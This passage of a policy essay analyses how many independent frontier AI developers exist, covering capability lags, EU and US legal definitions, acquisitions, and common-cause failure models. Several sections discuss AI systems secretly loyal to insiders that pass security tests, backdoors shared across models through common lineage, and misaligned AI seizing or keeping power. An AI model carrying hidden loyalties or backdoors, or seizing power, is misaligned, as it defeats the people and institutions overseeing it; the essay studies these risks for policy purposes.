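Rankings on individual tests differ from the overall ranking. Of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' October index, Anthropic models led four, OpenAI led two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot led one each. Moonshot's model was far behind overall but led Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Counting every developer that leads at least one test would give five.

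### Three, six or twelve months behind

The table below shows how many developers count under three cut-offs. The May figures come from applying Raschka's method to scores in Epoch AI's data, measuring the time since another developer first reached the same level. The December figures combine Raschka's lags with other published results. Each row adds to the names in the row above.

| Maximum lag | 28 May 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
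|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2: OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 6 months | 4: adds Anthropic, Meta | at least 5: adds Moonshot, Amazon |
| 12 months | at least 8: adds Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, xAI | at least 8: adds Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek |

In December, OpenAI and Google were well within three months of the leader, since no model had scored above 58 on Artificial Analysis' index as of late October and both companies had passed that score by mid-November. Meta is in the 12-month row because of a model from April, and a newer one might move it up. Z.ai qualifies because CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a model from December 2025, and DeepSeek qualifies because its latest model tied with GLM-5.3 in October. SpaceXAI and Alibaba may belong there too, but the 2026 scores used here are not enough to tell.

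Several developers are so close to a cut-off that a few days or points would put them on the other side of it. Moonshot missed the three-month limit in December by about two days, and Amazon met the six-month limit by less than a week. In May, Anthropic missed the three-month limit by about a week. The uncertainty in the scores matters more than any of these margins. OpenAI's best model scored 159 in May, which is within the uncertainty range of the best public models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so it was unclear whether two developers or four were at the front.

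### Models that the rankings leave out

Anthropic's ranking in May also shows that comparing only public models can understate how capable a developer's best model is. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive cyber work. Mythos Preview was one of the two models behind the jump that AISI measured, but the May figures for Anthropic use only the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. A ranking that included Mythos Preview might have put Anthropic level with OpenAI or ahead of it.

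The effect on the gap depends on how long each side holds its models back:

actual lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The public gap understates how far a follower is behind if the leader holds its models back longer. For example, if a follower appears three months behind and releases its models as soon as they are ready, while the leader waits three months, the follower is six months behind. If both wait equally long, the public gap is accurate. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and concludes that its estimate may be too low. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. Nobody outside the companies can measure these delays, so the size of the correction is unknown.

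Even a restricted model gives its developer only a limited head start. Five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyber exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks.

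### Does a lag of a few months matter?

How close a developer is to the leader matters little to most customers. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and its brief describes market leadership as highly contested. Cloutier and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A business that can switch to a slightly older model at a much lower price has some protection against the leader, so a count of competitors could reasonably include every developer within 12 months of it.

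The case for a stricter limit is that AI may speed up AI research. The capability gap between two developers is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of progress. At 14 index points a year, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points. If the leader's models made its research ten times faster, it would gain 35 points in the three months before the follower reached the same stage. That is slightly more than the difference between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026. The follower would still be only three months behind, but it might have no way to check or resist what the leader could do by then.

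A tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the current evidence for anything like it is mixed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. Usage is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Those tasks differ from training models, where results are often easier to check automatically.

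It also matters whether followers can use the leader's best model. Rivals can buy it to speed up their own research if the leader sells it, but if the leader keeps it private, only the leader accelerates, and the delay that public rankings miss becomes the most important advantage. The OECD lists both self-improving AI and selective access to the best models among the risks to competition, and gives the restricted release of Mythos as an example. Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders a head start on attackers. That is a real benefit, but a company that withholds a model for this reason could still gain a lead in research.

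## When do two projects count as one developer?

The counts by compute and by capability treat each company name as one developer. Regulators need a more exact rule to know who must file reports and pay fines. The European Union, California and New York each have one, and a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would add a federal one. Competition law has a separate test for when two companies have become one.

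### The European test

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that pays another to train a model and then releases it is the provider, and if several organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. A joint project of ten laboratories would therefore usually add one provider to the count, and a contractor that only trains models for others would add none. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

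Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. A company with a mediocre model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore escape these duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so DeepSeek could come under the duties with a model like V3. In this respect the European test is closer to counting developers near the leader than to counting by compute.

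All the versions that a provider makes from one large base run count as a single model. If another company does the further training, the Commission regards it as the provider of a new model only when the change is significant. The guidelines give a rule of thumb for this:

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used for the original model > 1/3

Further training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the ratio of new to original training compute is close to the ratio of new to original tokens. A company therefore becomes a provider only if it trains the model on more than about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, and it concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold at present.

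A company that does not know and cannot estimate the original compute has to use a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The American definitions

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology lists three of its definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model,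 and large ones must also publish a safety framework, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act originally defined frontier models more broadly. According to JD Supra, it included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment dropped the distillation clause and adopted California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Under the original act, if a company spent $20 million on compute to train a small model on a frontier model's outputs, the small model would itself have been a frontier model. The company would have been a "large developer" if its total spending on such models passed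 $100 million. Under the amended act, only the amount of compute matters, and the company is almost certainly outside the law.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also defines an affiliate as a person who controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. A parent company and its subsidiaries are therefore affiliates, but a minority investor is one only if its stake confers control. (The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, thinks that California's affiliates could include major investors.) Under the New York bill, a "person" can be a group of persons acting in concert. Read literally, this means that two companies that each put 6 × 10^25 FLOP into a shared training run could together be one frontier developer, although neither would qualify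 alone. The definition does not mention government bodies, whereas the EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a frontier project run by a government agency could count under the EU's rules but not New York's.

The affiliate rule combines the revenues of affiliated companies but does not treat them as one developer. If a large company owned two laboratories as separate subsidiaries, and each had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, New York law would count them as two large frontier developers.

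The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, again including affiliates. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, and an independent organisation would have to assess its safety measures. Development spending includes training, security and evaluation, but the definition does not list the cost of running models for customers. The government could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and it would have no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a developer. An efficient developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP would therefore remain outside the law.

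### Does further training make a new developer?

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model whose developer used just over 10^26 FLOP to train it, and trains it further with 10^25 FLOP of its own.

In the EU, the company is probably not a new provider, because its training used only a tenth of the original compute. But if nobody outside the original developer can estimate how much compute it used, a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and the company probably is a new provider because it used 10^25. Anyone with the weights can find the number of parameters, but not necessarily the number of training tokens, so the company and the Commission might disagree about whether an estimate was possible. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines also do not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications adds up. Four rounds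 of 10^25 FLOP would total 40% of the original compute.

In California, the further-trained model is a frontier model, since the original run counts towards its total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. However, the company is not a frontier developer, because it did not use 10^26 FLOP itself. The same is true under New York's amended wording. Hochul's memo on signing the original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also suggests that the original developer would keep some responsibility. If that developer files an incident report about a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified, it may describe the limits of its knowledge.

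The FRONTIER Act is less clear than California's law. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, but does not explicitly require the developer itself to have used that much. The natural reading is probably still that the company is not a frontier developer. On a broader reading, the original developer's 10^26 FLOP could count toward the company's total and make it one, though it would be a "large" frontier developer only if it also met the revenue and spending tests.

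The table applies the tests to this company and to two others that start from different models.

| Test | 10^25 FLOP added to a 10^26 model | 10^25 FLOP added to a 2 × 10^25 model | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP added to a 10^27 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | No (10%), if the original compute is known | Yes (50%) | No (15%), if the original compute is known |
| California and New York | No | No | Yes |
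| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | No | Yes |

The first two companies do the same amount of training, but only the second becomes a provider in the EU. The third does 15 times as much and is a frontier developer under all three American texts, but not a new provider in the EU. The European test depends on how much a company changed the model, and the American ones depend mainly on how much computing power it used. Neither shows whether the company can act independently. A company that adds 10% to someone else's model may inherit many of its flaws, but it alone decides what to do with its version, including whether to remove the safeguards.

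### How many companies do the laws cover?

The experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the *Safety and Security Chapter* of its code of practice gave the nearest thing to an official figure. In a statement published with the chapter in July 2025, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also asked the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

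Twelve organisations had a model above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, which is within that range, but the two groups are not the same. Inflection AI had already left frontier development, and a developer has no duties under the act if it keeps its models off the EU market. Providers without systemic-risk duties are a much larger group, which starts at about 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above that level, and another 126 that might be above it.

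The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. Readers could use this list to see which models the Commission counts and group them by provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026 but did not give the number of providers or models.

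California's Department of Technology does not give the number of covered developers alongside its definitions either. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) could give its clients only Epoch AI's forecast, which counts models rather than companies. The law may well cover more than the two developers whose published compute estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP, because a company knows its own compute even when outsiders do not. One could also count the safety frameworks that large frontier developers have to publish, although a company the law doesn't cover might publish one voluntarily. When the department recommends changes, the law requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

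### SpaceX and xAI

Ownership matters less under these laws than one might expect, as SpaceX's purchase of xAI illustrates. The purchase took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its share sale. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025, so three of Elon Musk's companies became one in less than a year.

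The merger reduced the number of companies by one but not the number of frontier developers, since xAI was one before the deal and SpaceXAI is one now. The person in control did not change either, so the number of independent decision-makers stayed the same. The filing describes the companies as having been "under common control", and SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale. Under New York's definition, xAI would probably have been an affiliate of SpaceX even before the deal, so the merger would not have changed which companies' revenues counted together.

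### Deals that move the staff but leave the company

Some deals have removed a developer without reducing the number of companies. In a "reverse acquihire", a large company hires a start-up's leaders and much of its staff and licenses its technology, but does not buy the start-up. The law firm Torys (2026) notes that the companies left behind are often too weakened to compete.

Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI in March 2024. According to *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the policy institute American Action Forum, Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Three months later, the founders of the AI start-up Adept and about two-thirds of its employees moved to Amazon. The American Action Forum puts Google's deal with the chatbot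 company Character.AI in the same category.

Only the Inflection deal changed the compute-based count. It removed an active developer above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no Microsoft model to replace it. Adept and Character.AI were not on the list, so their deals removed at most possible future entrants. Amazon has since come within six months of the leader, but we can't tell from a count whether Adept would have done so on its own.

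US authorities have investigated this type of deal without settling how to classify it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report certain large acquisitions in advance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is concerned that companies may evade this duty by presenting a takeover as hiring plus a non-exclusive licence, and that incumbents may be buying up young competitors (WilmerHale, 2026, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*). In March 2026 the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). By September the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured its deal with the chip company Groq for that purpose (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The authorities did not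 classify the Microsoft, Amazon or Google deals as mergers in any of these steps.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did classify the Inflection deal, concluding in September 2024 that it was a merger under British law (*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, 2024). The test is whether two enterprises have stopped being distinct. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the team that develops it is the core of the business (*Summary of phase 1 decision*). Hiring such a team may therefore be a merger even if no other assets change hands. In March 2025, by contrast, the CMA announced that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation as a merger, although Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI (*Merger Update*, 2025).

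The CMA still cleared the Inflection deal, because it saw no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. Inflection was not a strong competitor to Microsoft's existing chatbots, according to MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024). A regulator concerned with prices and choice for chatbot users could reasonably regard its loss as minor, but without Inflection, the number of organisations with a model above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 falls from three to two.

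## What does independence have to mean for each risk?

Two developers can be independent for one risk but not another. Anthropic and SpaceXAI have different owners and compete for the same customers, so a buyer worried about prices can count them as two developers. However, Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, so a decision by SpaceX's management could disrupt both. The US government also has authority over both. Counting independent developers therefore requires choosing a particular failure and establishing whether it could happen to one developer without happening to the others.

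Reliability engineers, who study how equipment fails, have a precise way to express this. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, call two items dependent when the failure of one changes the probability that the other fails. Developers A and B are then independent with respect to a given failure if:

Pr(A and B both fail) = Pr(A fails) × Pr(B fails)

A common cause makes the left side larger than the right. For example, a security hole in a cloud service could expose every lab that uses the service. The hole is the root cause, and the shared service is what engineers call the coupling factor. AI labs could also share other coupling factors, such as designs, hardware, software, staff and procedures. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a thief uses a model stolen from one lab to break into another. Dependence can also be negative,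 for example if a frightening accident at one lab makes the others more careful.

### The beta-factor model

The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each unit's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that disables every unit at once, and the rest happens to that unit alone. If each of n labs fails with probability q, then:

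Pr(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each of five labs has a 0.1 probability of failing, for example by missing a dangerous flaw in its model. If the labs are independent (β = 0), the probability that all five fail is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If a fifth of each lab's failure probability comes from a shared cause (β = 0.2), the shared part is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and each lab's own part is 0.08. The probability that all five fail is then 0.02 + 0.08⁵, or about 0.02, which is about 2,000 times higher than for independent labs.

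Almost all of the joint risk comes from the shared cause, so adding labs barely reduces it. Fifty labs that share this cause would still all fail 2% of the time, whereas two fully independent labs would both fail only 1% of the time.

AI labs have no long record of failures from which to estimate β. Engineers often use checklists to estimate it for industrial equipment. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of component. An older checklist by Humphreys gives values from 0.1% for the best designs to 30% for the worst. Critics of the IEC checklist find its questions ambiguous and its scores arbitrary, and a version for AI labs would have even less data behind it. But even a β of 0.5% would make a joint failure of the five labs 50 times more likely than if they failed independently.

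The beta-factor model also assumes that every shared cause disables all the units, which can be too pessimistic. The binomial failure rate model instead treats shared causes as shocks that each unit may survive. Suppose a shock has a 4% chance of happening and each lab has an even chance of surviving it. Each lab's shared risk is still 2%, but the probability that all five fail drops to about 0.0018, which is still about 180 times the figure for independent labs.

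### When one failure is enough

Sometimes harm follows if any one lab fails, for instance if each of them could release an AI system that nobody can control. Among five independent labs, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With β = 0.2 it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92⁵, or 35%. (The second calculation slightly understates each lab's total risk, because the shared and separate causes can coincide. Correcting for this gives 36%.)

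With a shared cause, the labs fail just as often on average, but they fail together more often, so there are also more occasions when none of them fails. The table shows the probability that at least a given number of the five labs fail.

| Number of labs that must fail | Independent | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 35% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

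In this example, the shared cause lowers the risk if one or two failures are enough to do the harm, and raises it if three or more are needed.

Separating the labs removes coupling factors, so it helps only when the harm requires several failures. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that removing root causes helps in every case. If five independent labs each halved their failure probability from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance of at least one failure would fall from 41% to 23%, and the chance that all five fail would fall 32-fold.

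### Which ties matter for which risk

The table below gives a rough judgement of how each kind of tie affects six risks. Control means shared owners or managers, compute means shared chips, clouds or data centres, and jurisdiction means being subject to the same government.

| Risk | What the harm requires | Shared control | Shared compute | Shared lineage | Shared jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
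| Insiders at one lab use its AI to seize power | They try, and every rival fails to stop them | Raises risk | Either way | Raises risk | Either way |
| A government commandeers all labs | Every lab complies | Little effect | Raises risk | Little effect | Raises risk |
| Every model has the same hidden flaw or backdoor | Most or all models have it | Little effect | Raises risk slightly | Raises risk | Raises risk slightly |
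| Rivals fail to detect or report wrongdoing | Every rival misses it or stays silent | Raises risk | Raises risk | Raises risk | Raises risk slightly |
| Market power | Sellers stop competing | Raises risk | Raises risk | Little effect | Little effect |
| A catastrophe that any single developer could cause | One lab fails | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Lowers risk |

### Insiders who use a lab's AI to seize power

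*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could let a very small group take power, even in an established democracy. Coups normally need the cooperation of many people, and AI could remove that need. Political leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The heads of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, pass security tests and later act on their behalf. A few executives or officials could also keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking.

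*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's restricted model has already made some of these routes more plausible, because a smaller group could now carry out targeted disruption.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their best systems with several parties, so that no group has exclusive access. A rival lab can serve the same purpose, but only if it has comparable AI, answers to different people, and does not need the plotters' permission to use its chips. A strict limit on how far the rival can lag, perhaps a few months, makes sense for this risk. A shared cloud provider could help by cutting off the plotters or hurt by conspiring with them, and a shared government could likewise help or hurt.

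Each additional lab also adds a group of insiders who might try. Suppose that there are n labs and that insiders at each one have a 5% chance of attempting a takeover that would get past every safeguard except rival labs. If each rival independently has a probability b of failing to stop them, then:

Pr(successful takeover) ≈ n × 0.05 × bⁿ⁻¹

With b = 0.5, the risk is 5% with one or two labs and about 1.6% with five. With b = 0.8, the risk doubles from 5% with one lab to about 10% with five. More labs therefore reduce this risk only if rivals are fairly likely to notice and resist. If rivals tend to fail together, the risk with several labs is higher than the formula gives.

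Critics of the work on coups question how much a human takeover matters compared with AI systems seizing power for themselves. If an AI could take over a country on someone's instructions and then hand power to them, it would at least be doing what its user wanted. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* accepted this as evidence that the AI was aligned, but argued that coup attempts would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. Plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily have people supervise it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to keep power for itself.

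A related objection is that anyone who thinks a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should check how protections against coups affect the risk of an AI takeover. Audits of AI systems probably reduce both risks, but keeping more labs may not. If each lab independently had a 1% chance of losing control of its AI, and one loss were enough for a takeover, going from one lab to five would raise the risk of an AI takeover from 1% to 4.9%. The chance of a coup would have to fall by 39 percentage points to make up for it. With a 0.1% chance per lab, a fall of 4 points would be enough.

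### A government that takes over every lab

Five labs with different owners, chips and models are effectively one if the same government can order all of them to hand over their systems. A sixth American lab would add little protection against the US government, while a Chinese or French one would add some, although its own government could commandeer it. The US government also has power over a foreign lab that trains in American data centres or cannot replace American chips.

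Having several labs in one country may still slow a takeover. Forethought notes that there is only one president and officials have limited attention, so the government can integrate more closely with one AI project than with several. Officials would also have to win over or replace several management teams, any of which could object publicly. Labs outside the government's reach would offer stronger protection.

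But having more labs increases the risk if the government needs only one of them. A leader who wants an army of loyal AI systems needs one willing supplier, and is more likely to find one when there are more labs to choose from.

### The same flaw in every model

Lineage matters most for the risk that models share a flaw. Two labs with different owners in different countries could train on the outputs of the same teacher model and inherit the same flaw, while one company could own two labs that build unrelated models. Shared data vendors and testing tools could also spread a flaw, and a government could order every lab in its territory to install the same backdoor.

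Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, partly to protect against secret loyalties. That protection works only if the providers' models have different origins. If a defence ministry uses three models to check one another's code and all three inherited the same backdoor, using three gives it no more protection against that backdoor than using one.

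The beta-factor model fits this case well. Here β is the share of a model's dangerous flaws that the other models also have. Researchers can roughly estimate β from how often models from different developers make the same mistakes, although ordinary tests would not reveal a deliberately hidden backdoor.

### Rivals who miss wrongdoing or keep quiet

A rival may fail to notice a problem at another lab if the two share a lineage, and may not report one it does notice if they share owners or depend on the same cloud company. The labs also share an interest in avoiding regulation, so they might all stay quiet about a problem that makes the whole industry look bad.

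One honest report may be enough to expose wrongdoing, so rivals fail as a check only if none of them reports it. Suppose each of four rivals has a 60% chance of missing or concealing it. If they are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If half of each rival's 60% comes from a shared cause, the chance is about 31%. Several unreliable rivals can therefore be a good check if they are independent, but a much weaker one if the same pressure can silence them all.

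Forethought also expects competition to give labs some reason to be careful. They might publish safety research to look responsible, or make safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. Scher, a researcher who commented on the note, was sceptical. He had not seen the labs compete on safety in the previous year, and he thought customers had paid little attention when OpenAI lost its safety team. He also guessed that fewer than 500 people could verify a technical argument that an AI system was aligned.

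Davidson replied that most people would not have to verify the argument themselves, because they could rely on a regulator or a government institute such as AISI. That is reasonable, but it creates a new shared source of error, because a mistake by an institute that everybody relies on would mislead all of them.

### Market power

Customers benefit when developers set prices separately and can't all raise them together. Ownership ties therefore matter most, followed by dependence on a cloud company that could raise every tenant's costs or favour its own lab. Shared model lineage does little harm and may help, because two companies that sell versions of the same open-weight model still compete on price.

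Market power grows gradually as shares become more concentrated, so the HHI describes it better than a probability that every developer fails. Part of Forethought's concern about a single Western project is access, since the project would have little commercial reason to sell better products to more people for less money. The government could require it to license its models to many companies but could later reverse that policy, whereas competitors have to keep selling to survive.

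### A catastrophe that any one developer could cause

Having more independent developers increases this risk. Scher compares building an advanced AI system to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. If one bad draw could be catastrophic, people should draw as rarely as possible and inspect every ball. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens several competing powers taking the same gamble to "global Russian roulette". If one lab has a 10% probability of failure, as in the earlier figures, five independent labs would each need a probability of about 2% for the group to be as safe as that one lab.

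The relevant count includes developers well behind the leader, because a system that could cause a catastrophe this year could still cause one if another lab built it next year.

Theft of model weights works in a similar way. In Scher's made-up example, hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single central project. With three separate labs they might have to divide their efforts, which could reduce the chance to 33% for each lab, but the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The 70% figure depends on the labs having different security. If the labs all relied on the same defences, the chance of at least one theft would be lower, but a successful attack would be more likely to expose all three.

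More developers may also make each one less careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses game theory to study a race in which teams can develop AI safely or cut corners to go faster. With more teams, there are more situations in which each team gains by cutting corners even though all would be better off if everyone were careful, and the situations in which teams choose safety without regulation disappear.

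*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Its illustrative figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, an 18-month period of very rapid progress carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40%. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest for the prize first closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

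If the three companies contributed equally and independently to these totals, each would pose a risk of about 37% at full speed and 16% under the caps. One company at full speed would then be almost as dangerous as three under the caps. The figures are judgements, so this only illustrates that strict enough regulation can reduce risk about as much as closing labs.

Davidson replied to Scher that one good lab could save the rest by sharing a reliable method of aligning AI, or by producing convincing evidence that standard training makes AI systems seek power. Five labs, two of which had solved alignment, seemed better to him than a single lab with a two-in-five chance of solving it. With the five labs, a solution certainly exists, but the other three labs may still be running dangerous systems.

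Who is right depends on whether two safe systems can contain three dangerous ones. Scher thinks attack is generally easier than defence, because people are easy to kill or threaten. He gave a 75% chance that a shared alignment method would meaningfully change the risk, but only 30% for experimental evidence and 20% for better company safety policies. Davidson expects good examples to matter more than bad ones for the next few years, but concedes that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

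### One Western project or several?

Forethought's note weighs several of these risks against one another. It uses "centralised effort" to mean that only one Western project would do base training, because the government had either merged the others into it or shut them down.

Merging would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies without a merger. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling all the chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might centralise in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and politicians who had justified a merger by the need to beat China might find it hard to order a pause.

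The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could expect more government help, but it would be a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier. It would also need many staff and buildings, which would give spies and hackers more ways in.

Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is probably bad overall because it would concentrate power. A centralised project would face no Western competitor and could keep its best systems to itself. They have not seen a plan that would reliably stop it from ignoring legal limits once it had become very powerful. They stress that their overall view is only a best guess, and that no one should be very confident that centralisation would be good.

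Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends partly on putting the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they have not modelled the trade-off in detail. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept all their arguments about power and still prefer one project. Another reader of the note objected that it matters which humans control an AI project only if humans still control the AI. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that separate companies might never secure their weights well enough, and that governments might fail to regulate the race between them.

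They think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. One of their suggestions is a central project that only does base training and safety testing, and shares its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Customers would have several sellers, and only one organisation would train new base models. But every company's product would be built on the same base model, so a backdoor in that model could reach all of them.

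Another proposal would require the leading lab to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, where effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms. This would limit the leader's advantage and might leave rivals strong enough to resist a takeover by the leader's insiders. But the rivals' models could then be derived from the leader's models, which they were supposed to check.

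## Do shared investors make competing developers less independent?

The cloud and chip companies that supply the leading AI labs also own parts of them. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns a large stake in Anthropic and competes with it. How much this reduces the labs' independence depends on the rights that come with each stake. These can include voting rights, board seats, vetoes over certain decisions, access to inside information and a share of the profits, and an investor can have some without the others.

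### Who owns what

Anthropic's ownership is the best documented, because the company had to disclose it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offering price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. In June, Nolan (2026) had valued Google's stake at roughly $135 billion when Anthropic was worth $965 billion, which implies 14%, close to the disclosed figure.

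Amazon still has notes, a form of loan, that it can exchange for Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year it lent the money (Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026)). Converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but it can convert only while it owns 12% or less, a limit it chose not to waive for the share sale. Google accepted a similar limit when it agreed to buy another $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering. If the purchase took Google past an ownership threshold, Anthropic would issue fewer shares and treat the rest of the money as a loan (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)).

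In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion. Both bought more in the same private sale as Google, where Nvidia paid $10 billion for about 120 million shares, less than 1% of Anthropic.

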